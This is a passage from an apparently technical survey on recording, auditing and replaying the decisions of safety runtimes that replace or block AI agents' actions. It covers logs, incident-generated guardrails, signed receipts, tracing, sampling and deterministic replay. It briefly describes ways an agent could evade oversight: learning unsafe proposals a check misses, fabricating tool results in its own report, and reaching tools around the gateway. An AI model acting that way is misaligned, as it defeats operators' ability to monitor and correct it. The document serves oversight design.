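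| Method | What the log needs besides the executed action |
|---|---|
| Replacement with a fixed fallback | The proposed action and the version of the fallback |
| Replacement by random draw | The proposed action, and the set of actions from which the software drew |
| Projection | The proposed action, the limit, the distance measure, and whether the calculation succeeded |
| Masking | The actions available to the agent, those removed, and the probabilities before removal if the system can supply them |
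| Choice from a ranked list | The whole list and the position of the action that ran |

The last row is a variant from Alshiekh and colleagues, in which the agent submits several actions in order of preference and the shield runs the first safe one. The shield uses its own action only if every action on the list is unsafe. If the log kept only the action that ran, a reader could not tell whether it was the agent's first choice or its third.

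The checks in Krasowski and colleagues' survey may reject a safe action but never accept an unsafe one, if the system model they rely on is correct. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that the proposed action was unsafe. Runtimes for language model agents rarely have such a system model, and their checks can also accept unsafe actions. A log entry is more accurate if it describes a proposed action as "rejected under clause 3" rather than "unsafe".

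### Why the log needs both actions

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and the runtime replaces 40 unsafe proposals. The team retrains the agent, and over the next 1,000 decisions the runtime replaces 15. A log of only the executed actions contains no unsafe action in either period, so it doesn't show whether the retraining had any effect. If the runtime also stores the proposed actions, an investigator can see that the rate of unsafe proposals fell from 4% to 1.5%.

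If the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that fall is roughly 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But an agent may repeat a rejected proposal several times within one run, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The tasks may also have become easier, or the team may have loosened a rule so that the runtime replaced fewer of the same proposals. To check whether a looser rule contributed, the investigator can apply one version of the rule set to the stored proposals from both periods.

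The difference matters most when the runtime fails. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that an agent trained behind a shield may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training ends. If the database runtime failed open, the agent's proposals would reach the database unchanged. The 4% and 1.5% would then be estimates of how often the agent would take an unsafe action. Someone who saw only the zero in the log of executed actions might conclude that the agent was safe to leave unsupervised.

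The log must record the executed actions as well as the proposed ones, because someone reading only the proposals could conclude that 40 unsafe actions had taken place.

The same point applies to software that looks for changes in an agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues compare an agent with a baseline of its earlier behaviour under the same goal, to separate worrying drift from ordinary adaptation. If that baseline consisted of executed actions, the effect of a new rule could be mistaken for a change in the agent, and replacement actions could hide a real change.

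### What the agent learns from a replaced action

If a system trains the agent on its own experience, someone has to decide what the training data should contain after a replacement. An ordinary training example holds the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the runtime replaces an action, there are two actions to choose from, but only the one that ran has an outcome. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. The table applies them to the deletion case, with an illustrative reward of 1 for clearing out the accounts and a penalty of 2 for a rejected proposal.

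| What the learner receives | Training example | What the agent may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Delete, reward 1 | Deleting the rows works |
| Proposed action with a penalty | Delete, reward −1 | Deleting the rows is a bad choice |
| Executed action | Quarantine, reward 1 | Quarantining the rows works |
| Both | Delete, reward −1; quarantine, reward 1 | Quarantine is better than deletion |

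In the first row, the agent gets credit for a deletion that never happened. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as the shield stays in place, because the shield will replace the same proposal with a safe action every time. Training this way can also easily produce an agent that depends on its runtime.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the options on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor (a small flying vehicle). They used five learning algorithms and repeated each training run with ten random seeds. On the quadrotor, the harder task, training on the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. It also outperformed the average of the agents trained without a safety check. Training on the executed action, alone or together with the penalized proposal, helped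 with projection but reduced performance with replacement.

They suggest this is because a replacement usually differs more from the proposal than a projection does, so the agent would be learning from an action it was unlikely to choose. The harm was most visible with PPO, an algorithm that assumes its training data comes from the agent's current behaviour.

Earlier experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues gave the opposite result on penalties. In one, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15 × 9 grid while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. Only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best route. The versions that received penalties or proposed one action at a time found worse routes. The best option therefore seems to depend on the task and the algorithm. Neither paper tested language model agents, so these results are better evidence that the choice matters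 than of which option an operator should use.

The same choice arises when a team trains a language model on transcripts of the model's past work. If a transcript shows the model requesting a deletion, followed by a message that the task succeeded, training on it may reinforce the deletion request. If software changes the request in the transcript to a quarantine, the model trains on a call it never made.

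A penalty can also make the intervention count misleading. Krasowski and colleagues note that in other environments a penalty might fail because of reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing what its designers intended. A fall from 40 replacements to 15 could mean that the agent has become safer, or that it has learned to make unsafe proposals the check doesn't catch. An investigator would need evidence of outcomes to tell which.

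### Tracing a new model to the decisions behind it

To explain a retrained agent, an investigator needs its lineage, the chain of versions and records it came from. The lineage starts with the previous model version and the identifiers of the decision records that supplied the training data. Each training example should also include a record of which action the learner received.

The log should store the reward and the penalty separately. The penalized deletion in the table above has a reward of −1, but an unpenalized deletion that went badly might have the same total, so a later reader could not tell from the total alone whether the team had used a penalty. Shared identifiers also prevent one decision from being counted as several. Training on both actions produces two examples from one decision, and Alshiekh and colleagues' agent could make up to four updates from one decision when it ranked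 three actions.

The lineage must include the rule set too, because the runtime is part of the world the agent learns about. Let $T(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. With a fixed replacement for each rejected proposal, the agent experiences

$$T_\varphi(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1 \\ T(s,g(s,a),s') & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=0 \end{cases}$$

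To the database agent, proposing a deletion moves rows into quarantine. If the team changed the rule so that the runtime blocked deletions outright, the same proposal would have no effect, and further training could change the agent's behaviour even if the training method stayed the same. Alshiekh and colleagues' argument that learning will converge requires the probabilities of the substitute actions to stay constant. A team that revises its rules during training breaks that condition, so the record should show which rule set applied to each training example.

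Changes to the agent's prompt or stored memory need the same kind of record as retraining, with the old and new text, the author and the time the change took effect. For any change to the learned policy, the team should keep a runnable copy of the previous version in case they need to restore it.

### Rules written from incidents

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that automatically writes new rules from incidents while the agent is working. After each step, the system selects the incident rules that apply to the tool the agent just used. The agent then examines its surroundings to decide whether each rule's condition is true. If an incident has occurred, the agent follows the rule's instructions for containing the damage and restoring a safe state, then ends the task. Finally, the system has the agent write a guardrail rule to block similar plans in future.

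In one AIR example, a user asks a coding agent to organize a project folder and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The incident rule detects the copy, and the agent deletes it and checks that no other sensitive files remain exposed. To write a new guardrail, AIR collects the agent's plan, the tool call, the observed state and the condition that identified the incident. The guardrail blocks any plan that "suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders."

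That rule differs from the one that detected the incident. It would block copying a harmless system file and miss a sensitive file stored outside the system directories. A reviewer can notice this only by comparing the new rule with the incident that prompted it, so the rule needs a permanent link to that incident's record.

Xiao and colleagues ran the same tasks three times, adding or refining guardrails after each incident. They used a coding agent, an agent that did household tasks in a simulation, and a web-browsing agent.

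| Agent | Tasks | Incidents without guardrails | Incidents in the second round | Incidents in the third round | Guardrails at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household simulation | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules were enough for 54 incidents, so a typical rule covered more than the case that prompted it. But every round used the same tasks, so the results are stronger evidence that the rules prevent repeats than that they would work on new tasks. Xiao and colleagues also ran 85 safe tasks, and AIR reported no incidents in any of them. Those runs tested incident detection, so a separate test is needed to measure how often the generated guardrails block harmless plans.

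AIR took 36 to 94 seconds on average to write a guardrail, depending on the type of agent. At that speed, a rule can take effect before anyone has read it. Xiao and colleagues also had a language model write the incident rules, and found that some were too narrow and others too vague. For example, a rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave would miss other dangerous objects. A rule that a microwave "may cause a fire hazard" could flag safe behaviour. They conclude that people need to check and correct such rules.

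The published guardrail format contains a name, the tool that triggers the check, the condition, and an instruction to block. It has no fields for the incident, the previous wording, an approver or a date. If AIR refined a rule in the second round and kept only the new text, nobody could later explain why the runtime had allowed an action in the first round.

AIR's rules are written in ordinary language, and a language model determines whether they apply. A new model might apply the same rules more strictly or more leniently, which would change the verdicts while the recorded rules stayed the same. The version of the rule set should therefore identify the model that interprets it. In AIR, that model is the agent itself, so one upgrade could change both what the agent proposes and what the runtime blocks.

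### What the record of a rule change should hold

The record of a policy update should begin with the decisions that prompted it and the reason for the change. The reason is needed because the same intervention could lead one team to tighten a rule and another to relax it. The record should also contain complete copies of the old and new policies, with their thresholds and classifiers, since an investigator may need to run either one.

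The record needs separate fields for the rule's author and its approver. If software wrote the rule, the author field should contain the software's name and model version. If nobody reviewed the rule, the approval field should record that fact and the name of the person who allowed rules to take effect without review.

Before a policy update takes effect, the team should test the new version on past cases. The record should identify those cases and include the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. A single figure such as "95% unchanged" could hide that the new rule permits several actions that the old one stopped.

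A policy update may not take effect when it is approved. A large system may run several copies of the runtime, which may load the new rules at different times, so each copy should log when it switched. The record should also state whether the new version applies to runs already under way.

Finally, the record should name the version to restore if the change goes wrong and the people who may order the rollback. A rollback should create a new entry, so that the faulty version stays in the history along with the decisions made under it. Restoring the old rules doesn't reverse those decisions or undo anything the agent learned while the faulty rules were in force.

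### The rule change after the deletion

The day after the deletion, the team examines the separate scores and notices that the bulk-deletion rule's score of 0.5 doesn't exceed the threshold by itself. The runtime would therefore allow an equally large deletion from a table without customer data. The team revises the rule and stores the following record, whose details are again illustrative.

| Field | Stored value |
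|---|---|
| Change | Rule set 14 to rule set 15 |
| Triggering record | Decision 2071 |
| Reason | The bulk-deletion rule cannot stop a deletion without help from another rule |
| Old version | Returns 0.5 for any deletion of more than 1,000 rows |
| New version | Returns 1 for any deletion of more than 1,000 rows without an approval on file |
| Author | A database engineer on the operating team |
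| Approval | Head of data, at 11:20 |
| Test on past cases | 200 earlier deletion proposals: 191 verdicts unchanged, 9 changed from allow to replace, none from replace to allow |
| Reviewer's note | Two of the 9 were routine clean-ups of temporary tables, which will now need approval |
| Time of effect | 12:00, including runs already under way |
| Rollback | Restore the text of rule set 14 as a new version; the manager on duty may order this |
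| Learned policy | No change to the model, the prompt or the memory |

If the agent proposes fewer bulk deletions in the following weeks, an investigator can use the last field to rule out retraining or a new prompt as the cause. The agent may instead be receiving different tasks, or responding to the messages it gets when the runtime replaces a deletion.

Suppose at 11:40 on the day of the change, the agent deletes 3,000 rows from a table of former suppliers without approval. The customer-data rule returns zero and the bulk-deletion rule returns 0.5, so the runtime allows the deletion. An investigator who knew only that the head of data had approved the new rule at 11:20 would conclude that the runtime had failed to apply it. The time of effect shows that rule set 14 was still in force, and that the agent deleted the rows in the 40 minutes between the new rule's approval and the switch.

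## Where records are captured and how they are linked

No single program has all the information needed for the record of decision 2071. The harness has the text the model received, the runtime has the verdict, and only the database can confirm how many rows reached quarantine. The operating team therefore has to collect evidence in several places and link it. An agent can influence some of those places more easily than others, so the choice of where to collect evidence also affects how far an investigator can trust the record.

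### Five places to capture evidence

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses | Can the agent influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The agent's stated reasons and its account of the work | Anything the agent omits or gets wrong | Yes, completely |
| The harness | The model's context, the calls it requests and the results it receives | Effects outside the harness, such as a job that runs later | Yes, if the agent can change the harness's code or files |
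| A gateway in front of the tools | Each call that arrives, the caller's identity and the verdict | The model's context, and calls that take another route | Only through the calls it sends |
| The operating system or network | Programs started, files opened and connections made | The purpose of an action, unless it also captures the model's traffic | Yes, if the agent has administrator rights |
| The receiving service | The request that arrived and its effect | Blocked calls, and the reasons for the others | Only through the requests it sends |

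An agent's own report can be wrong without intent to deceive. If the database agent ended its task with the message "inactive accounts deleted", an investigator who relied on it would look for a deletion that never happened. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) raises a similar concern about commercial monitoring products that collect traces from inside the agent's process. A bug or a malicious instruction that affects the process can also affect the trace.

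Capturing evidence in the harness removes some of this influence. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a harness that signs a receipt for each tool call it runs, using a key the model cannot access. If the model's output reports a mailbox search but no receipt exists, the harness can detect that the search was fabricated. The receipt contains the number of results, the call's duration, and hashes of its input and output. The signature doesn't cover the number of results or the duration, so someone could change either value without invalidating the signature.

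A gateway is further from the agent, on the route to its tools. Luo and Leon-Garcia call theirs an agent mesh, and it produces audit events for the interactions it checks, whichever framework the agent uses. A gateway receives the arguments of a tool call but usually not the conversation that led to them, so its decision record needs a link to the harness's copy of the context.

The operating system can record what programs do even when they avoid the gateway. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel, to capture both the agent's exchanges with its model and the system calls that programs use to open files or connect to the network. An investigator needs both because, as Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe*, the same change to a system file can be harmless or malicious depending on the request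 behind it.

### Actions that happen after the agent has finished

AgentSight matches actions to model responses afterwards, using process ancestry, closeness in time and similar text. Bao and colleagues argue that this fails when an agent writes a file and an unrelated program acts on it hours later. The program doesn't descend from the agent's process, and too much time has passed to match the two events.

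The AgentLoupe system gives each new prompt a numbered label and passes it on at every step. A process inherits the label of the process that started it. When a labelled process writes a file, the file receives the label, and so does any process that later opens the file. Network connections pass labels on in a similar way. An investigator can then follow the label from a later action back to the model interaction that led to it.

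Labels that spread this way could soon cover much of the machine. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label at each independent prompt and storing a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues tested it on one delayed action and on one case where two sessions shared a file, and traced both to their source. They haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread, so these two successes are weak evidence of accuracy on a busy machine. AgentLoupe increased completion times by 4.5% to 8.0% on three tasks with Claude Code.

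### Why the actor should not be the only witness

The operator usually controls the harness, the gateway and the operating system, so a dishonest operator could change all three records. Figuera proposes that the service receiving a call should sign for it. Merchants in Mesopotamia used the same idea when they had named third parties witness their clay contracts.

In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service signs a receipt containing the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the contents so that only the agent's owner can read them, and publishes the receipt in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator has the signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. Most of the similar projects that Figuera compares leave signing to the operator's side. The agent platform signs in Agent Receipts, a separate program next to the agent signs in Pipelock, and a gateway signs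 in AgentROA. Signet comes closest to Sello, because the tool server signs its own responses.

Receipts can't replace decision records. Like the database's own log, a receipt for decision 2071 would show the move to quarantine but not the proposed deletion, because a service can sign only for calls it receives. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to take part.

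A gateway has a different gap, because an action that reaches the database by another route leaves no decision record. An investigator can look for such actions by comparing the gateway's records with the database's. Let $D$ be the set of actions the gateway let through or substituted, and $E$ the set of changes the database made under the agent's credentials. Then

$$E \setminus D$$

is the set of changes without a decision, each of which points to a bypass or a lost record. The reverse, $D \setminus E$, contains authorized actions that had no effect, such as a move that a crash interrupted. If the database logs 120 changes and the gateway has records for 118 of them, the investigator has two changes to explain. The comparison works only if the agent has its own credentials, because a shared account would mix its changes with those of other software.

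### Trace and span identifiers

Engineers already use distributed tracing to follow a request through several services. A trace covers the whole request and has one identifier. Each piece of work within it is a span, which has its own identifier, start and end times, and the identifier of its parent, the span that led to it. Kubernetes' *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal from the open-source project for running software across many machines, includes an example in which an agent tries to delete a customer's data:

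1. The agent's software creates a trace identifier and a span for the model call.
2. The model requests the deletion, and the software creates a span for the tool call, with the model call as its parent.
3. The software sends the request to the gateway with a `traceparent` header, which contains the trace identifier and the tool call's span identifier.
4. The gateway creates its own span in the same trace, with the tool call as its parent.
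5. The gateway adds a span for its authorization check and another for the rule that decided the outcome. No rule permits the deletion, so a default rule denies it.

An investigator can follow the parent links from the denial back to the model call. In the example, the agent's span for the tool call has the status "OK" even though the gateway refused the call. A reader with only the agent's half of the trace could conclude that the deletion succeeded.

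Kubernetes also recommends using the same trace identifier for retries. In Nian and colleagues' email example, the shared identifier would connect the blocked message to the reworded one. The proposal requires a span only for the rule that determined the outcome, so for decision 2071, which depended on two rules together, the runtime would also need the optional spans for other rules.

### Delegation and outside services

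When an agent starts a sub-agent, it can pass on the trace identifier, and the sub-agent's first span has the delegating span as its parent. This shows which agent called which, but not what the sub-agent had permission to do. Kubernetes would send two more identifiers with each request, one for the user who delegated authority and one for the agent carrying out the work. In a chain of three agents, these fields cover only the two ends, so an investigator would have to recover the middle from the spans. Similarly, authorization software typically reduces a delegation chain to the most recent caller, as Tallam notes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*.

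An outside service may ignore the operator's trace identifiers. Sello instead uses the authorization token that the agent presents to the service. Each receipt includes a hash of the token, and the owner uses this hash to find the receipt in the public log. But if the agent uses one token all day, the hash doesn't identify a particular decision. The owner could also compare the receipt's input hash with a hash of the replacement action, but two identical calls would produce the same hash. The idempotency key of decision 2071 would distinguish them if the service copied it into one of the receipt's optional fields.

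### Causal order when clocks disagree

Suppose the database's clock is five seconds behind the runtime's. The runtime sends its command at 14:03:08, and the database starts the move at once but records the time as 14:03:03. A log sorted by time would show the rows moving four seconds before the verdict. A parent link from the move to the command corrects the order, because the database couldn't have carried out a command before the runtime sent it.

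Programs can also keep a logical clock, a counter that goes up by one at every event. Each program attaches its counter to the messages it sends, and the receiver updates its own:

$$C_{\text{new}} = \max(C_{\text{own}}, C_{\text{message}}) + 1$$

If the runtime numbers its command 41 and the database's counter is at 17, the database records the command's arrival as 42. An effect therefore always has a higher number than its cause, but a higher number doesn't prove that one event caused the other.

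If no chain of messages connects two events, an investigator can order them only by their timestamps. These establish the order only if they differ by more than the possible clock error, so each machine should regularly log how far its clock differs from a common time source. Timestamps can also be missing, as some were in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

A timestamp may also be deliberately false. Someone who stole a service's signing key could backdate receipts to before the theft. Sello checks whether the key was valid when the public log accepted the receipt, and ignores the receipt's own timestamp.

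### OpenTelemetry and guardrail verdicts

Linked records are easier to search if every service uses the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for monitoring data, including a set for generative AI. The project created a separate repository for that set in May (OpenTelemetry, 2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a blog post from the vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the repository still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August.

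OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the field list on the project's main site, covers the agent's identity and version, the model, the messages, and each tool call's arguments and result. It has no field for a guardrail's verdict, the rule behind the verdict or the version of the rule set, and none of its nine named operations is a guardrail check. The closest fields describe evaluations of a model's response, such as a relevance score with the label "pass" or "fail". The new repository may contain later additions.

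*OTEP*, a May 2026 enhancement proposal by the contributor eeee2345, suggested verdict fields for the rule, the versioned rule set, the severity and the action taken. A maintainer replied that the project doesn't generally use such proposals for field names. eeee2345 closed the proposal the same day to continue the discussion in the new repository, so the closure doesn't mean that the project rejected the idea.

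Vendors have defined their own fields. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* includes the decision, the reason, the policy version, a hash of the input and whether the guardrail modified the content. Microsoft recommends recording each check as a child span of the operation it protects. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* describes a guardrail product that builds its spans from an interaction log after the request has finished, so a crash during the request could leave the trace without guardrail spans.

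None of these formats fully describes a replacement. Kubernetes proposes the values "allow" and "deny", and eeee2345 proposes "allow", "block", "warn" and "ask". Microsoft's fields can show that a guardrail changed the content, but not the new content. A runtime that replaces actions would need its own field for the replacement.

Even the agreed names cause problems while they are still changing. Kubernetes' example uses `gen_ai.system` for the model's provider, but OpenTelemetry has replaced that name with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for one name would miss records that use the other, so each service should log which version of the conventions it follows. OpenTelemetry also lets software filter or shorten recorded messages, so a trace can follow the conventions and still lack the context an investigator needs.

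### Sampling

Tracing can produce so much data that operators keep only a sample. Suppose a request passes through five services, and each keeps 10% of traces. If they decide independently, the probability that all five keep their part of the same trace is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or once in 100,000 requests. About 41% of requests would leave at least one fragment ($1 - 0.9^5$), so the operator would have plenty of data but almost no complete chains. If the first service decides and passes its decision on, the whole chain survives once in ten. The `traceparent` header includes a flag that services can use for this.

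A 10% sample can be enough to estimate how often the runtime intervenes, but an investigator usually wants to know about a particular case. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the sample would include about four of the 40 replacements. Operators should therefore keep the full trace of every intervention, not just a sample.

The first service often decides whether to keep a trace before the runtime has judged any action. Every service could instead hold its spans until the run ends, then keep them all if an intervention occurred. This requires more storage, and a long run may exceed the space available. Alternatively, the runtime can send its decision records to a separate store that keeps everything. The verdicts would then be kept, but the earlier steps might be lost unless each record includes the context and the proposed action.

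The exemption should also cover permitted actions that are hard to reverse. If the operator exempted only interventions, the trace of the 3,000-row supplier deletion, which the runtime allowed, would have a 90% chance of being lost.

### Traccia's separate governance records

Traces that survive sampling may still disappear when the operator clears old data. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that stores governance records in a separate database, including the register of AI systems, people's reviews of flagged traces, and incident reports. Scheduled clean-up deletes raw traces according to the customer's billing plan but keeps the governance records. A reviewer's decision can therefore outlast the trace it refers to, and whether anyone can still check that decision depends on how much of the trace the platform copied.

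A separate database can't recover what the platform never captured. Traccia collects data from inside the application's process, which exposes it to the weakness Figuera describes. It also sets a sampling rate at start-up and by default limits nesting to ten spans, so a long delegation chain could lose its deepest steps. Some of its guardrail findings come from markers in the developer's code, others from signals sent by the model's provider, and others from keywords in error messages. An investigator needs to know which method produced a finding, because a keyword match is much weaker evidence than the other two that a guardrail acted.

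Most of the authors work for Algen.AI, and the paper presents their system. Its only example is a loan-approval assistant, and it reports no measurements of completeness, speed or usefulness to auditors. The example includes a guardrail that blocks a request before it reaches the model, but Naik and colleagues describe the current system as mostly "observe and alert" and leave active blocking of agents' operations to future work. The paper provides some evidence that designers can separate the two kinds of record, but less that doing so has helped anyone reconstruct an intervention.

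## Replaying a decision from its record

Linked records let an investigator check a decision as well as read about it. This is usually called "replay", but people use the word for procedures that prove very different things. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) identifies seven claims that the word can refer to, ranging from "the stored file is identical, byte for byte" to "the outside world is in the state the log implies". A system can satisfy some of these claims and fail others.

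### Three procedures called replay

In decision 2071, the runtime moved 4,000 customer rows to quarantine instead of deleting them. An investigator could replay this decision by displaying the stored events in order, by applying rule set 14 to the stored inputs to see whether the verdict is again a replacement, or by giving the stored context to the same model to see whether it proposes the deletion again.

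| Procedure | What runs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the events | A viewer | What the system stored, and in what order | Whether the verdict followed from the rules |
| Recomputing the verdict | The rule set | That the stored inputs and rules lead to the stored verdict | Whether the inputs were true |
| Running the model again | The agent's model | That the stored context can lead to the stored proposal | What a different result means |

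A display can't reveal a wrong verdict. If a bug made the runtime block an action that its rules allowed, the viewer would show the block and nothing would look out of place. A display may also be incomplete. Jin and colleagues' runtime redacts events before passing them to the host application, so a reader may not see everything the runtime processed. From here on, "replay" alone means recomputing the verdict.

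### The replay theorem

Bhadane and colleagues prove that replay works in their design. In symbols, the verdict is

$$v = D(L_{\le k},\, a,\, R,\, V)$$

where $L_{\le k}$ is the log up to position $k$ (the log prefix), $a$ is the proposed action, $R$ is the set of values the engine read, and $V$ is the set of pinned versions of the rules, thresholds and authority tables. The theorem states that if these four are the same, the engine returns the same intervention.

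The argument has three steps:

1. The software starts from the stored initial state and applies the logged events in order up to position $k$, which gives the same state as before.
2. The stored values and rule versions are unchanged and still available, so the engine receives the same inputs.
3. The engine reads nothing else and makes no new model call or outside lookup, so its fixed rules return the same result.

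The theorem is close to the claim that a calculation gives the same answer twice. It is useful mainly because it identifies what a designer has to control. Time is an easy input to overlook. If the agent's permission ends at 18:00 and the engine reads the computer's clock, an investigator who replays the decision at 20:00 may get a different verdict. Bhadane and colleagues therefore require that an expiry be logged as an event before any action that depends on it.

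The order in which rules run can be another hidden input. In one of Nakajima's counterexamples, two components respond to the same event. One sets a field to 1 and the other to 2, so the final value depends on which runs last. Bhadane and colleagues' engine takes the most restrictive result, which is the same in any order. A runtime whose rules can overwrite each other's results would need to log the order.

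The proof of this theorem uses only one of the paper's four assumptions, that the log and the rule artifacts never change. The other three are that every relevant event enters the log before any later action that depends on it, that interception is complete, and that new events cannot interrupt the final check. Together, the four assumptions support a stronger claim, that every irreversible action starts under a decision that is still current.

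A replay that returns the original verdict doesn't show that the log is complete. Suppose someone had approved the deletion of the 4,000 rows, but the approval never reached the log. The replay would still return the original verdict, because neither the runtime nor the investigator would have the approval.

Bhadane and colleagues replayed each of their 42 scripted cases three times under each configuration and got byte-identical decision records. This is good evidence that their test software has no hidden inputs, but weaker evidence that an investigator could replay a real decision a year later, on another machine and after several upgrades.

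### What a matching verdict does not show

A replay reproduces errors in the inputs. If software that reads insurance documents records a loss of $7,200 as $2,700, the engine will approve the claim without senior review every time. A replay also omits rules that nobody wrote down, since the engine can't enforce them in either run.

The theorem also applies only inside the runtime, so it doesn't cover direct database edits or rule out duplicate effects. The facts can change after the runtime sends a payment but before the bank completes it. The replay would still correctly return "allow", and an investigator would need the bank's records to learn what happened to the money.

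### When a later event makes a record stale

Bhadane and colleagues' rule for outdated approvals applies to any decision record, which they call stale once a relevant event follows it. If the runtime made decision $d$ at log position $k$ after reading the set $R_d$, the record is still current at position $n$ only if

$$W(e_i) \cap R_d = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i \text{ with } k < i \le n$$

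where $W(e_i)$ is the set of facts and rule versions that event $e_i$ changed.

Once a record becomes stale, it stays stale. If an appraiser in the insurance example corrected the $7,200 estimate back to $4,800, the amount would match the approval again, but the payment would still need a new decision because the test is based on events and the log still contains both changes. An investigator can therefore search the log to find out whether a record was current, without judging how much a change mattered.

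In the scripted cases, this rule identified all 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. The runtime held 14 of those actions and had to compensate for the other, which had already gone out. It sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 in a version that never rechecked an approval. That version was built to miss such changes, so the comparison is weak evidence about a runtime that reapplies its rules just before each action.

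The rule depends on an accurate read set. If the set leaves out a fact that mattered, an outdated approval will still count as current. If it includes too much, people have to repeat decisions for no reason. In a stress test with 10 to 20 irrelevant events after each approval, treating every change as relevant caused 74 new evaluations, while using the declared read set caused none.

A stale record can still be correct. An investigator should stop the replay at position $k$ to check the original approval, or at the moment of payment to check whether the payment should have gone ahead. Including anything later would judge the runtime on information that could not have been available to it.

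### Why running the model again may give a different answer

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the database agent proposes deletion 40% of the time in a given state. A single rerun would fail to reproduce the deletion 60% of the time, even with a perfect record. In a hundred reruns, about 40 deletions would be consistent with the record, while none would strongly suggest that the model or the context had changed.

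Operators can remove this randomness by storing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, or by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always choose the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that commercial models can still give different answers at temperature 0.

The cause is a combination of rounding and shared servers. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic,

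$$(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 1 = 1 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 10^{20} + (-10^{20} + 1) = 0$$

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor divides up its sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token follows from different text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that setting a seed makes the sampling repeatable but does not remove these numerical differences.

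Thinking Machines Lab solved this by rewriting the affected calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which is called batch-invariant inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. In tests of 50 trials each with a small model, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs per test, while deterministic mode produced only one. Deterministic mode was 34.35% slower on average with the two faster of three attention backends, compared with a 61.5% slowdown in Thinking Machines Lab's version. At the time, SGLang's deterministic mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, or models spread over more than two processors.

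Later work has focused on the slowdown this method causes. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needed determinism, the whole batch's throughput fell by 56%, and suggests that this may be why operators mostly use the method for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the work so that the model always processes batches of the same shape, which lets the server keep most of its faster routines. Operators who want to rerun an agent's model should check whether their server had a deterministic mode switched on during the original run, because turning it on afterwards won't reproduce an output that depended on an unknown batch.

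None of this helps if the model has changed. A provider may put new weights behind an existing name or withdraw the old model. The decision record should contain the exact model version instead of a general name such as "latest", although the decision can't be rerun on that version once the provider has removed it.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) observes that agents make the problem worse because each output affects the next step. If each of ten steps had a 90% chance of matching the record, the whole run would match about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

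### Using stored answers instead

The alternative is to store each answer and return it during the rerun. *The Log is the Agent* (2026), Nakajima's earlier paper, describes a runtime called ActiveGraph that does this for both model and tool responses, so a rerun makes no new model calls. A match with the original run shows that the surrounding software turns those answers into the same actions, but doesn't test whether the model would give the same answers again.

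Using the tools' stored responses in a rerun also prevents accidents. *The Trace Replay Your New Model Cannot Trust* (2026) notes that if a rerun calls a real invoicing tool, the call may create a duplicate invoice, fail because someone has deleted the customer, or return a new invoice number that the next step doesn't expect. It also notes that a rerun with stored responses no longer tests the tool.

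Two runs are hard to compare directly because their timestamps always differ. Bernstein's *deterministic replay*, the documentation for a tool that runs agents, describes a hash of each run that covers the order and content of events but not their times, so two runs with the same decisions produce the same hash.

Stored answers can be missing, too. Nakajima examined 5,540 logs from an ActiveGraph experiment and found 36,251 requests to a model but only 36,227 responses. Each of the other 24 requests was the last event in a run that failed. If the missing response were from a tool that deletes rows, it would be unclear whether the rows had been deleted, just as it would be after a crash during the action, so a rerun shouldn't simply send the request again.

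### Replay divergence

Many systems don't store their current state separately, because they can rebuild it by processing the log from the beginning. That works if the software always interprets an event the same way. If a language model interprets the events, a new model version or a revised prompt can produce a different state from the same log. Srinivasan (2026) calls this problem "replay divergence" in *A Methodology for Selecting and Composing Runtime Architecture Patterns*.

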